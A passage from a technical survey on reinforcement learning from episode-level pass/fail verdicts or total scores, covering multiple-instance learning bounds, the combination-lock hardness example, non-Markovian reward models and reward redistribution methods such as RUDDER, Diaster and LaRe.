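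This formula gives a rough idea of what an agent can learn from a verdict of "failed because some step was wrong". Wrong steps are the positive examples, and a successful episode is a negative bag. The table assumes episodes of 100 independent steps.

| Share of wrong steps | $\gamma$ | Data needed, relative to clean step labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.91 | 1.1 times |
| 1% | 0.37 | 2.7 times |
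| 5% | 0.006 | 160 times |
| 10% | 0.00003 | 34,000 times |

Verdicts are nearly as good as step labels for an agent that rarely makes mistakes, but almost useless for one that gets 10% of its steps wrong. Shorter bags help a lot, and with the same 10% error rate, the factor falls to 2.6 for bags of 10 steps.

### What dependence changes

Without independence, the learner faces two difficulties, one of which is computing time. In *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, Sabato and Tishby (2011) describe a proof by Auer and colleagues about rules that set an allowed range for each feature, such as a key's length and width. If the bags can be arbitrary, no algorithm can find a good rule of this kind in time polynomial in both the bag size and the number of features, unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

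That is a worst-case result, and the amount of data needed isn't the obstacle. Sabato and Tishby prove that the number of bags needed to predict new bag labels grows only with the logarithm of the bag size. They also show how to turn any efficient learner that can handle one-sided mistakes into an efficient learner for bags. *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time* (2017) gives efficient algorithms for specific types of rule, again without assuming independence.

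The other difficulty is that bag labels may not determine the labels of the members. Doran and Ray imagine learning to recognise a spoon from photographs labelled "spoon" or "no spoon". If every photograph with a spoon also has a fork, and forks never appear without spoons, no number of photographs can show which object is the spoon, though a learner could still label every new photograph correctly. Doran and Ray prove that the members' labels can be learned if $\gamma$ is above zero, so that forks sometimes appear without spoons, even if the members of a bag otherwise depend on one another.

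Neural networks add a problem of their own. Many use attention pooling, which converts each member into a list of features $z_i$, averages the lists with learned weights $a_i$, and classifies the result. It is tempting to treat a high weight as a sign that the member is positive. Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, compare this with a network that classifies each member first and then averages the predictions:

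$$\text{attention pooling: } g\Big(\sum_i a_i z_i\Big), \qquad \text{prediction pooling: } \sum_i a_i\, g(z_i).$$

They prove that attention pooling doesn't guarantee correct labels for single members, even if it predicts bags well, because training applies the classifier $g$ only to mixtures. Prediction pooling, which they call conjunctive pooling, does guarantee them under their assumptions. But those assumptions must exclude cases like the fork and the spoon, because a network that puts all its weight on the fork would also classify every photograph correctly.

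A few direct labels can resolve some of these ambiguities. One labelled photograph of a fork would be enough in the example above. *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (2023) studies bag labels computed from the hidden labels by any known rule. It uses a small directly labelled set to rule out models that are wrong almost everywhere, such as the one that reversed every label in the half-positive bags.

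### From bags to episodes

If every step is either right or wrong, an episode's total divided by its number of steps is a label proportion. If an episode passes only when every step is right, a failure is a multiple-instance label, and some researchers train reward models as multiple-instance learners for this reason. Guarantees that assume the members of a bag are independent are harder to apply to episodes, because the steps of an episode affect one another.

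Suppose an agent closes a pop-up window that appears only after the agent has made a mistake. Closing the window is right, but only 3 of the 10 steps in these episodes are right, compared with 60% of steps overall. The 2023 debiasing formula subtracts the 5.4 right steps expected among the other nine from the episode's total of 3, so closing the window gets a label of −2.4 when its true label is 1. Training on more episodes of the same kind would only reinforce the error.

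Proportion matching avoids this mistake because it estimates all the steps together. If other episodes show that the surrounding steps are bad, the regression can attribute the low total to them. The episodes must still vary enough to separate the steps' contributions. Jia and colleagues' guarantee for logged episodes takes a similar approach, but relies on the Markov property and good coverage instead of independence.

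Verdicts have a worse problem with steps that repair mistakes. Under an all-success rule, a correct click on "undo" appears only in episodes that contain an earlier mistake, and all of those episodes fail. Its $\gamma$ is zero, so an agent can't learn from verdicts alone that the click was right.

The label of a step in an episode can also depend on order, whereas the photographs in a bag keep their labels when shuffled. A click on "pay" may be correct after the agent has checked the delivery address and wrong before. A model that looks at each click on its own would have to give both the same label, so the state has to include the earlier steps that affect whether a click is correct.

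An agent also influences which episodes it learns from. As it makes fewer mistakes, more of its episodes succeed, and each success confirms all the steps in that episode at once. If it explores enough, it can run an episode that includes one of two suspect steps but not the other, to help tell which is at fault.

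## What if the verdict is not a sum of step rewards?

Most of the methods so far that estimate step rewards from scores rely on those rewards adding up to a total. If one step's reward changes, the total changes by the same amount, whatever the other rewards in the episode are. This lets a learner combine evidence from different episodes. But many real judgements aren't sums of step rewards. Suppose an agent orders lunch on a website, and its user says only whether the result was a success.

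| How the verdict arises | Example |
|---|---|
| From an underlying score | The user is more likely to approve the more of their wishes the agent meets |
| All-success rule | The order passes only if the dish, address and payment are all correct |
| From order or memory | Paying is right after checking the address and wrong before |
| From the whole alone | The user likes some combinations of dishes, though no dish is good or bad by itself |

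### A verdict drawn from an underlying score

Chatterji and colleagues describe each episode by a list of $d$ numbers, $\phi(\tau)$, which the learner can calculate from the log. They assume that the chance of a pass follows a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \tau) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w^\top \phi(\tau)}}$$

The weights $w$ are unknown. An episode $\tau$ with a score $w^\top\phi(\tau)$ of 0 passes half the time, and one with a score of 2 passes 88% of the time. The feature vector $\phi(\tau)$ has norm at most 1 and $w$ has norm at most $B$, so scores lie between $-B$ and $B$.

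The features can be visit counts, which add up over steps, but a feature could also record whether the agent checked the address before paying. The model can therefore handle judgements about the order of steps, or about the whole episode, if someone knows which features matter.

Even when the score is a sum, the curve changes how the agent should behave. Suppose the agent can either play safe, which leaves its score unchanged, or gamble, which adds or subtracts 3 with equal probability. Both choices give the same average score, but they give different chances of passing. If the score so far is 3, playing safe passes 95% of the time and gambling 75%. If it is −3, playing safe passes 5% of the time and gambling 25%. The best action therefore depends on what happened earlier, even if the agent sees the same screen in both cases.

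The algorithm of Chatterji and colleagues is again optimistic. Before each episode, the agent does the following.

1. It estimates the weights by regularised logistic regression on all past verdicts.
2. It estimates the dynamics from transition counts, as UCBVI-TS does.
3. It gives every possible episode an optimistic score, which is the predicted chance of a pass plus a bonus for unfamiliar features (capped at 1 together), plus a bonus for each rarely tried step.
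4. It runs the policy with the highest average optimistic score. This policy may use the full history of the episode.

With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the regret is at most about

$$\left[H\sqrt{(H+S)SA} + H^2 + \sqrt{c\,d}\,\left(d^3 + B^{3/2}\right)\right]\sqrt{K},$$

ignoring logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with $K$. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, even though the agent never sees more than one bit per episode.

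The other factors are very large. In the earlier problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, using scaled visit counts as features gives $d = 40$. An agent that learns nothing loses at most 1 per episode, and the bound falls below that only after more than 100 billion episodes, compared with 3.2 million for Efroni and colleagues' algorithm with noisy totals. The bound probably overstates how long learning takes, so the result is best read as proof that learning from verdicts is possible.

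The factor $c$ reflects a real difficulty, however. It is the largest value of $1/(p(1-p))$ over all episodes and allowed weights, where $p$ is the chance of a pass. It equals 4 if every episode has a 50% chance of passing, but about 22,000 if scores can reach 10 or −10. Verdicts provide very little information at such extreme scores. An episode with a score of −10 passes about 5 times in 100,000 and one with a score of −8 about 34 times, so an agent that almost always fails gets little evidence when it improves.

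Splitting the episode helps a lot in this case. Du and colleagues study agents that receive a pass-or-fail verdict on each of $m$ equal segments. Their upper and lower bounds on regret both contain the factor $e^{H r_{\max}/(2m)}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step. For $H = 24$ steps and $r_{\max} = 1$, this factor is about 163,000 with one verdict for the episode, 20 with four verdicts and 1.6 with a verdict on every step. If the agent instead receives the sum of each segment's rewards, the bounds barely depend on $m$.

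Liu and colleagues found the same contrast in simulations with 1 to 24 segments. Shorter segments reduced regret when the feedback was a verdict but made little difference when it was a sum. With verdicts, regret generally rose when the segments were uneven in length, especially when one was very long, because the verdict on a long segment falls on the flat part of the curve.

Step 4 is hard to compute for the same reason as in Efroni and colleagues' optimistic algorithm, and here the chance of a pass isn't a sum over steps either. Chatterji and colleagues offer a second algorithm, which requires that features add up over steps, that features from different steps don't overlap, and that some policy can explore each direction in feature space.

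The second algorithm gives every step its own bonus. It then plans backwards from the last step, tracking the current state and three rounded running totals, one for the score and two for the bonuses. The agent has to explore more to make these simpler bonuses safe. In episode $t$ it follows an exploratory policy with probability $1/t^{1/3}$, which is 10% in episode 1,000 and 1% in episode one million. The algorithm's regret grows with $K^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{K}$.

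Chatterji and colleagues' experiment uses REINFORCE rather than either algorithm. An agent moves around a 10-by-15 grid for 30 steps and passes if it spends the last three steps at or next to a goal. The agent learned a good policy from the verdicts. Random movement sometimes ends near the goal, which gives REINFORCE some successes to start from.

### A lock with one secret choice per step

Under an all-success rule, the verdict is the product of the step rewards, $\prod_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h, a_h)$, where $r_h$ is 1 if step $h$ is correct and 0 otherwise. Successful episodes can then be too rare to learn from.

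Ren and Xie prove how hard this can be with an example that works like a combination lock. At each step the agent picks one of two actions, and a secret code determines which is right. The lock opens only if every choice is right. The agent has a log of episodes in which the choices were random, and each episode is marked as open or shut.

With 20 steps there are $2^{20}$ codes, so a random episode opens the lock once in 1,048,576 tries on average. Every other episode shows only that one particular code is wrong. Ren and Xie prove that no method can get around this. With $n$ logged episodes, the expected loss in the worst case is at least

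$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 - n \cdot 2^{1-H}\right),$$

where a perfect policy scores 1. For 20 steps, this means that an agent with 262,000 episodes or fewer still loses at least 1/8. The number required doubles with every extra step.

The same lock is easy with other feedback.

| Feedback on a 20-step lock | Episodes needed to find the code |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong for each step | 1 |
| Number of right steps | At most 21, if chosen well |
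| Open or shut | About a million random ones |

One episode with step labels is enough because if a choice is wrong, the other one must be right. With exact totals, the agent can run one episode, then change one choice at a time and see whether the total goes up or down. With verdicts, changing one choice makes no difference to the verdict unless the other 19 are already right. An expert who named the first wrong step would also make the code easy to find.

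As in the earlier example with two actions per step, the state-action coverage $C_{\text{sa}}$ is only 2, while the trajectory coverage $C_{\text{traj}}$ is $2^H$. The lock therefore shows that Jia and colleagues' guarantee for totals, which needs only a small $C_{\text{sa}}$, doesn't extend to every scoring rule.

Collecting its own data wouldn't help the agent much. It could avoid trying the same code twice, but it would still need about 524,000 attempts on average.

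The lock is a worst case because the agent starts with no idea which choices are right. If the agent that produced the log got each step right 90% of the time, it would open the lock in about 12% of its 20-step episodes. In the earlier estimate from multiple-instance learning, verdicts were also useful to agents that rarely made mistakes and nearly useless to others.

### What the scoring rule hides

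Ren and Xie also ask which scoring rules still allow efficient learning from a log. They consider rules that compute the score backwards from the last step. At each step, a function $\sigma_h(u, v)$ combines the step's reward $u$ with the score $v$ of everything after it. For an ordinary return, $\sigma_h(u,v) = u + v$, and for the all-success rule, $\sigma_h(u,v) = uv$.

An agent can lose information in two places. The first is the scoring itself, because different step rewards may produce nearly the same episode scores. Ren and Xie measure this with

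$$\kappa = \max_{r \ne r'} \frac{\sum_{h} \mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\left[(r_h - r'_h)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\left[(R(\tau; r) - R(\tau; r'))^2\right]}.$$

The numerator is how much two candidate sets of step rewards differ, and the denominator is how much their episode scores differ on the log. Two opposite codes for the 20-step lock differ at every step but give different verdicts in only two of the million possible episodes, so $\kappa$ is at least $H \cdot 2^{H-1}$, or about 10 million.

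The second loss occurs in planning. When the agent works backwards, it assigns each step a target value, $T_h^r = \sigma_h(r_h, v_{h+1})$, where $v_{h+1}$ is the expected score of what follows. The second coefficient compares differences in step rewards with differences in these targets:

$$\chi = \max_{\pi,\, v,\, r \ne r'} \frac{\sum_{h} \mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\left[(r_h - r'_h)^2\right]}{\sum_{h} \mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\left[(T_h^{r} - T_h^{r'})^2\right]}$$

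For an ordinary return, the later score cancels in the difference and $\chi = 1$. Under the all-success rule, any difference at step $h$ is multiplied by the chance that all later steps succeed. If that chance is 1%, the targets for a right step and a wrong step differ by only 0.01, and $\chi$ can be as large as 10,000. If success is impossible after some step in the log, right and wrong choices there have the same target, and $\chi$ can be infinite.

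For scores between 0 and 1, and rules that are smooth enough, a generalised version of OPAC needs about

$$\frac{\kappa H^2 C_{\text{sa}} + \chi H^4}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. The smoothness conditions require $\sigma_h$ to be linear in the later score and never to magnify it.

Ren and Xie apply this framework to several other rules.

| Rule | What it hides |
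|---|---|
| Game over: the episode stops counting after the first reward of zero or less | Whether and when the failure happened |
| Exponential utility: $e^{\lambda \sum_h r_h}$, where $\lambda$ sets the attitude to risk | Can require exponentially many episodes, like the all-success rule |
| Maximum: only the best step counts | Everything about the other steps |

Under the game-over rule, a ten-step episode that starts with rewards of 1, 1 and −1 scores 1 whatever the later rewards are, and so does an episode with ten rewards of 0.1. The score therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that failed disastrously at step 3 from one that made steady progress. The theorem covers neither this rule, which changes abruptly at zero, nor the maximum, which isn't linear in the later score.

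A large $\kappa$ suggests that learning may be hard but doesn't prove it. It measures how well the agent can recover the step rewards, which the agent may not need. For an ordinary return, $\kappa$ is infinite if the candidates include the earlier example of shifting 0.3 between the first and second steps. Ren and Xie need a separate argument to show that sums behave as if $\kappa$ were 1. In their example for the maximum rule, the last step always earns the top reward of 1, so earlier rewards never change the maximum and $\kappa$ is again infinite. But the agent has nothing to learn in this example, because every policy that the log covers scores 1.

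A more practical limitation is that the learner has to know the scoring rule. A manufacturer can state that a product fails if any part is defective, but a person judging a long piece of work may not be able to say how they combine its good and bad points.

### Mostly correct and completely correct

*The Critical Horizon* points out that maximizing the number of correct steps is the wrong objective under an all-success rule, even when step labels are available. An agent that gets each of 100 steps right independently with probability 0.99 averages 99 correct steps, but it gets all 100 right only $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the time.

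This calculation alone doesn't show that the two objectives favour different agents. If all steps are independent and equally reliable, raising the accuracy of each step improves both the average and the success rate. The objectives conflict when errors cluster. Suppose a second agent makes no mistakes in half of its episodes and ten in each of the others. It succeeds 50% of the time but averages only 95 correct steps. Training for average correctness would favour the first agent, even though the second succeeds more often.

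Optimising success directly can give a much weaker training signal than optimising the number of correct steps. If each of $H$ steps is independently right with probability $p$, the average number of correct steps is $Hp$ and the chance of complete success is $p^H$. A slight increase in $p$ raises the chance of success by $p^{H-1}$ times as much as it raises the average number of correct steps. For 100 steps, that factor is about 0.006 at $p = 0.95$ and 0.37 at $p = 0.99$.

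*The Critical Horizon* therefore proposes a gradual switch between the objectives:

$$J_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_h r_h\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_h r_h\right]$$

Training begins with $\lambda$ near 0 and raises it towards 1 as the agent becomes more reliable. This makes sense for an agent that starts out weak, but the first term requires step labels, so an agent that receives only verdicts can't calculate it.

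### A rater with a memory

People who watch an episode from beginning to end may judge each moment in light of what came before. A good step may seem less impressive after an earlier mistake, and psychologists have found that people give extra weight to the most intense moment of an experience and to its end. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, represent such effects with a hidden state $m_t$:

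$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t} R(s_t, a_t, m_{t+1}), \qquad m_{t+1} = \delta(m_t, s_t, a_t)$$

The score $G$ is still a sum, but each reward also depends on the hidden state, which the function $\delta$ updates after every step. The hidden state can represent the rater's mood or memory, or a fact about the world that the rater can see but the agent's state leaves out. The learner has to estimate $R$, $\delta$ and the starting value of the hidden state from episode scores alone.

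Early and colleagues treat each episode as an ordered bag, as in multiple-instance learning, and compare four neural networks. Three contain an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a short list of numbers as its memory.

- The memoryless network predicts a reward for each step separately and adds them up.
- The embedding LSTM reads the episode and predicts the total from its final memory. It estimates the reward for a step by how much the predicted total changes after that step.
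- The instance LSTM predicts a reward from its memory at each step and adds these rewards up.
- The skip-connection LSTM does the same, but its output layer also sees the features of the current step directly. Its memory then only has to store what matters from the past.

They tested the networks on five simulated tasks. In the first four, the agent moves around a plane for 100 steps and its state contains only its position.

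| Task | What the score depends on besides the current state |
|---|---|
| Timer | The treasure zone costs 1 per step until step 50 and earns 1 per step afterwards |
| Moving | The treasure zone slides left and right over time |
| Key | The treasure is worth nothing until the agent has visited another zone to collect a key |
| Charger | The treasure is worth more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone |
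| Lunar Lander | After 50 steps on the landing pad, the craft should take off again and hover |

The memoryless network predicted episode scores very poorly, and the skip-connection LSTM was the most accurate on average. The key task results show why it matters how a network computes its total.

| Network | Squared error, episode score | Squared error, step reward |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 7.76 | 0.011 |
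| Embedding LSTM | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| Instance LSTM | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| Skip-connection LSTM | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The embedding LSTM predicted the total best, but its step rewards were almost as inaccurate as those of the memoryless network. Its training did not require the step rewards to be sensible, whereas the other two LSTMs had to build the total from explicit step rewards.

The researchers then trained agents on the learned rewards and added the network's memory to each agent's state. Of the three LSTM versions, the skip-connection LSTM produced the best agents and the only ones that reliably learned to hover in Lunar Lander. On Timer and Lunar Lander, these agents beat agents that had the true rewards and the true hidden state. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned memory was easier to use than the true hidden state, and that some errors in the learned rewards may have helped guide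 the agent.

Agents that received the true rewards but not the hidden state performed poorly. An agent that can't tell whether it has the key can't know whether to look for it or head for the treasure, even with accurate rewards.

All the labels in these experiments came from programmed scoring functions, so the results don't show that the method can capture a real person's memory or mood. The labels were also numerical scores rather than verdicts. The researchers knew that two numbers could describe the hidden state in every task, so they gave the LSTMs a memory of exactly that size. To imitate unreliable raters, they swapped labels between episodes in the first four tasks. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the skip-connection LSTM did as badly as the memoryless network with clean labels. But random swaps are a mild test, since a person's errors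 are likely to be systematic.

### Adding history to the state

Every verdict can be written as a sum of step rewards if the state at each step is the complete record of the episode so far. Every step except the last gets a reward of zero, and the last gets the probability that the overseer passes that record. These rewards add up to the expected verdict under any scoring rule, so the theory of learning from totals applies.

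This is formally correct, but including the history expands the 20-step lock from one state per step to more than a million states in total, and each code ends in its own state-action pair. State-action coverage becomes trajectory coverage, as it does for a language model whose state is everything written so far, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ rises from 2 to $2^{20}$. The guarantees for totals still hold, but they now require about as many episodes as there are codes, or more.

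Evidence from different episodes also can no longer be combined, because two episodes that differ in their first click never share a state again, even if the agent does the same thing afterwards. In the earlier comparison with shop receipts, each receipt would list a single item that appears on no other customer's receipt.

A short summary of the history can work much better. In the key task, the agent only needs to add whether it has the key. This doubles the number of states but lets all episodes in which the agent has collected the key contribute to the same estimates. *The Critical Horizon* similarly notes that you can always add context to a model's states until the future depends only on the current state, but the state space grows. Each yes-or-no fact doubles the state space, so ten facts multiply its size by 1,024.

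The agent also has to be able to work out the summary. For the lock, the summary would only need to record whether every choice so far has been right, but the agent can't work that out without knowing the code. In the key task, by contrast, the log records whether the agent entered the key zone, and a network can learn from the scores that this matters.

If a judgement of the whole episode has no short summary, the agent can still learn with REINFORCE, as long as it sometimes succeeds. On the 20-step lock, an agent that starts with random choices makes no updates until the lock first opens, which takes about a million episodes on average.

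## How can one episode score be spread over the steps?

REINFORCE weights every action in an episode by the same score, so an agent may need many episodes to learn which actions are useful. Reward redistribution instead uses the score to estimate a reward for each step, called a proxy reward, and trains the agent on these estimates. Good proxy rewards leave the best policy unchanged and arrive soon after the steps that earned them. The least-squares method described earlier can estimate them when there are only a few types of step. Most of the methods below use neural networks, which can also estimate rewards for steps the agent has never seen.

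### Why a late score slows learning

Many algorithms learn the value of a step by temporal differences, moving each estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next step. Suppose an agent keeps repeating a ten-step episode that scores 1 at the very end, and each update moves an estimate 10% of the way. After one episode, only the estimate for the last step has changed, to 0.1. After two, the estimate for the ninth step is 0.01. The first step's estimate doesn't change until the tenth episode, when it rises by one ten-billionth. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates needed to correct such estimates grows exponentially with the delay.

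An agent can also use Monte Carlo estimates, which credit each step with all the reward the episode earned afterwards. The score then reaches the first step at once. But each estimate includes the randomness of all the later steps, and averaging that out takes many episodes.

Moving the reward closer to the steps that caused it helps with both problems, provided the task stays the same. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two versions of a task return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both, which means the best policy is also the same. One way to ensure this is to make the proxy rewards in each episode add up to its original score. The two versions are then return-equivalent even if the proxy rewards divide the score badly among the steps, although a bad division may not speed up learning at all.

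### RUDDER: rewarding changes in a forecast

RUDDER (return decomposition for delayed rewards) predicts the final score after every step and rewards each step for how much it changes the prediction.

1. The agent runs episodes and stores them, keeping in particular those whose scores came as a surprise.
2. An LSTM learns to predict the final score from the steps so far. Call its prediction after step $h$ $g_h$, with $g_0 = 0$.
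3. Step $h$ gets the proxy reward $\hat r_h = g_h - g_{h-1}$.
4. A correction at the end, $R(\tau) - g_H$, adds whatever the last prediction missed.
5. The agent trains on these rewards with an ordinary algorithm, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose an agent orders lunch in five steps and scores 1 for a correct order.

| Step | Forecast afterwards | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the restaurant's site | 0.5 | 0.5 |
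| 2. Opens the order history | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3. Scrolls down | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4. Adds the wrong dish | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 5. Swaps it for the right dish and pays | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Correction | Actual score: 1 | 0.1 |

The rewards add up to 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 − 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1 because each forecast is added once and subtracted once. Most of the 0.5 for step 1 is the agent's average score on this task, which step 1 would get in any episode. If the agent had paid for the wrong dish and scored 0, step 2 would still have received 0.3, and the later steps would have cancelled it out.

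*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) applies the same approach to conversations. The last turn receives the final score minus all the credit already given. In this example, step 5 would receive a reward of 0.7, and there would be no separate correction.

With a perfect forecast, the delay disappears completely. Nobody can predict which way a correct forecast will move next, since any predictable move should already be in it. The expected future reward is therefore zero after every step, and the agent can judge an action by its average immediate reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the expected proxy reward equals the difference between consecutive $Q$-values of the original task:

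$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r_h] = Q^\pi(s_h, a_h) - Q^\pi(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1})$$

The advantages also stay the same as in the original task. Learning them becomes a matter of taking averages.

A real network can forecast the score well and still assign credit badly. If the last screen shows the complete order, the network can read the score off that screen and ignore how the agent got there. RUDDER therefore gives the network the change between consecutive states, so that each event shows up only once. (In the Atari experiments the network also saw the current frame, so the shortcut wasn't fully closed.)

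Using an LSTM matters for a similar reason. A network without memory makes each forecast from scratch, so small errors can look like progress or setbacks. If each forecast has an independent error of 0.1, a step that changes nothing gets a proxy reward of about 0.14, positive or negative. An LSTM carries most of its forecast over from the previous step, so its errors at neighbouring steps are similar and largely cancel when one forecast is subtracted from the next.

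### Fitting rewards that add up to the score

Another approach is to fit a network $\hat r(s,a)$, instead of a table, using the earlier least-squares regression on episode totals. This has two practical problems. The network must process every step of a 1,000-step episode to learn from a single score, and because there are far more steps than scores, many sets of step rewards fit the scores equally well.

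IRCR, a method that Gangwani, Zhou and Peng published in 2020, avoids both problems by treating all steps of an episode alike. Each step gets the average score of the episodes in which it occurred. This uniform redistribution needs no reward model.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, found a method that covers the whole range between these two. It picks a random subset $I$ of $k$ steps from an episode of $H$ steps, scales up their predicted rewards, and compares the result with the score:

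$$L_k = \mathbb{E}_{\tau, I}\left[\left(R(\tau) - \frac{H}{k}\sum_{h \in I} \hat r(s_h, a_h)\right)^2\right]$$

The scaled sum is right on average, but it varies with the choice of subset, and squaring turns this variation into a penalty. Ren and colleagues show that

$$L_k = L_H + \frac{1}{k}\left(1 - \frac{k-1}{H-1}\right)\mathbb{E}_\tau\left[H^2\, \mathrm{Var}_\tau(\hat r)\right],$$

where $L_H$ is the ordinary least-squares loss and $\mathrm{Var}_\tau(\hat r)$ is the variance of the predicted rewards within an episode. For $k = H$ the penalty vanishes. For $k = 1$ it is so strong that the best solution is uniform redistribution, with each score divided by the length of the episode.

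The earlier step types A, B and C, with true rewards of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, show the effect. Suppose the agent has run the episodes AAA, AAB, ABC, BCC and BBB once each and received scores without noise.

| Steps in the subset | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 3 (least squares) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Small subsets pull the estimates together, because each step takes on some of its neighbours' credit. In this example that only does harm, since five exact scores are more than enough to determine three unknowns. When a neural network has few scores to learn from, the same pull can keep it from fitting them with extreme step rewards that happen to sum to the right totals. The 2021 experiments used $k = 64$ by default for episodes of up to 1,000 steps, which reduces the weight of the penalty to about 1.5% of its value at $k = 1$.

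Ren and colleagues tested this on MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to make robots walk, run or stand up. They ran each method 30 times per task. Their method generally learned faster than RUDDER and IRCR and ended with better policies. Without the variance penalty, it did worse on most tasks, so the smoothing, a side effect of saving computation, was useful there. Larger subsets generally helped, but going from 64 to 128 steps made a clear difference only in HalfCheetah, the task with the longest episodes. All the runs used 256 steps per update, so each update had room for only two subsets of 128.

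### Cutting episodes in two

RUDDER learns to predict the whole score and gets each step's share from the differences between successive predictions, while least squares divides the score among steps directly but ignores their order. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) try to combine the benefits of both in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*. Their method, Diaster, cuts an episode at a random point and trains a network to score each part so that the two scores add up to the real one. The proxy reward of step 10 is the score of the first ten steps minus the score of the first nine.

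The score of the first nine steps covers only those steps, while a RUDDER forecast also includes what the agent is likely to earn later. The score doesn't have to be a sum of step rewards, so it can reflect the order of the steps. But the same action in the same state can then get different rewards after different histories, which makes training unstable. A second network therefore learns the average difference in score for each state and action. When Lin and colleagues left out this network, performance fell on all four tasks they tried.

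They also varied the number of cuts. With no cuts, the network learns to predict the score but not to divide it among the steps. With a cut after every step, the method becomes ordinary least squares. Both extremes did badly, and one or five cuts worked best.

### Choosing what the reward can depend on

A simulated humanoid robot has a state of 376 numbers, most of which have little to do with the task. With only one score per episode, a network can easily tie the reward to the wrong numbers. *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes a causal approach, which Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Latent Reward* as filtering out the features that don't affect the reward.

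Qu and colleagues use a language model to choose the features instead. Their method, LaRe, gives GPT-4o a description of the task and of the numbers in the state. GPT-4o writes five candidate programs, each calculating a few features that matter for the task, and then merges them into one. LaRe runs the merged program on random states and sends any error messages back to GPT-4o until the program works. LaRe then trains a small network to turn the features into step rewards, using least squares on the episode scores.

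The check is necessary because without it between 0% and 40% of the programs ran, depending on the task. In the humanoid stand-up task, the programs reduced the 376 numbers to between five and six factors on average, including torso height and the size of the joint forces. The average correlation with the true step reward rose from 0.20 for the original numbers to 0.49 for the factors. In a predator-and-prey game, it rose only from 0.01 to 0.12.

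On some tasks, agents trained with LaRe did better than agents that received the true step rewards. Qu and colleagues attribute this to factors such as stability, which help a robot stay on its feet but aren't part of the true reward. The comparison with other redistribution methods isn't quite even, because LaRe's prompt for the humanoid says that the robot should stand up without excessive force, and both goals are part of the true reward. The other methods had to infer everything from the episode scores. The theory behind LaRe also assumes that the factors contain everything the reward depends on. If the language model leaves something out, training on more episodes won't correct the omission.

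*Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026) makes the factors depend on the agent's current subgoal, since a movement that helps it reach a key may be useless once it has the key. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) keeps the original features but estimates how uncertain each step reward is, and uses similar steps to help estimate each other's rewards. If the uncertainty is held fixed, its loss reduces to ordinary squared error.

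### Splitting the score of a bag

Redistribution also works within a bag of steps. In automated bidding for advertisements, for example, purchases are rare and arrive in clumps. *EBaReT* (2025) divides the total of each bag $B$ among its steps by the formula

$$\hat r_t = \frac{e^{d_t/\beta}}{\sum_{j \in B} e^{d_j/\beta}} \times \text{total of the bag},$$

where $d_t$ comes from a network that distinguishes expert bidding from other bidding, and $\beta$ sets how even the split is. For a bag with ten purchases and three steps with $d$ values of 2, 1 and 0, setting $\beta = 1$ gives rewards of 6.7, 2.4 and 0.9, and setting $\beta = 10$ gives 3.7, 3.3 and 3.0.

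The parts always add up to the bag's total, but the formula can't give a step negative credit in a bag that did well, so it would have rewarded the wrong dish in the lunch example. A designer also can't avoid the problem by treating the bag as a single decision because, as Gao and colleagues point out, the agent sees the result of each step before it chooses the next.

### How much redistribution helps in practice

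RUDDER gives the clearest gains on small tasks designed to have a long delay. In one, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid. Moving up and then right loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other opening earns 50 immediately and nothing later. An ideal redistribution moves the 150 points to the second step, so the reward for completing that opening is 100 instead of −50. RUDDER learned the task far faster than temporal-difference learning or hand-designed reward shaping, and its lead grew exponentially with the delay.

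The results on ordinary Atari games are more modest. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard policy gradient method) and compared it with PPO alone on 52 games. RUDDER learned faster on 32 of them and had the higher final score on 29. The improvement was considerable on four games, including Bowling, that the team picked because their rewards are delayed. They warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards arrive promptly, since training the LSTM takes extra time.

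Later methods have mostly competed on MuJoCo.

| Method | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized return decomposition | MuJoCo, 30 runs per task | Generally ahead of RUDDER and IRCR |
| Diaster | 7 MuJoCo tasks, 5 runs each | Ahead of RUDDER on all seven and of the other two on most; slightly behind them on one |
| LaRe | 4 MuJoCo tasks and 6 tasks for teams of agents, 5 runs each | Ahead of all three others where tested, and sometimes of training on true step rewards |

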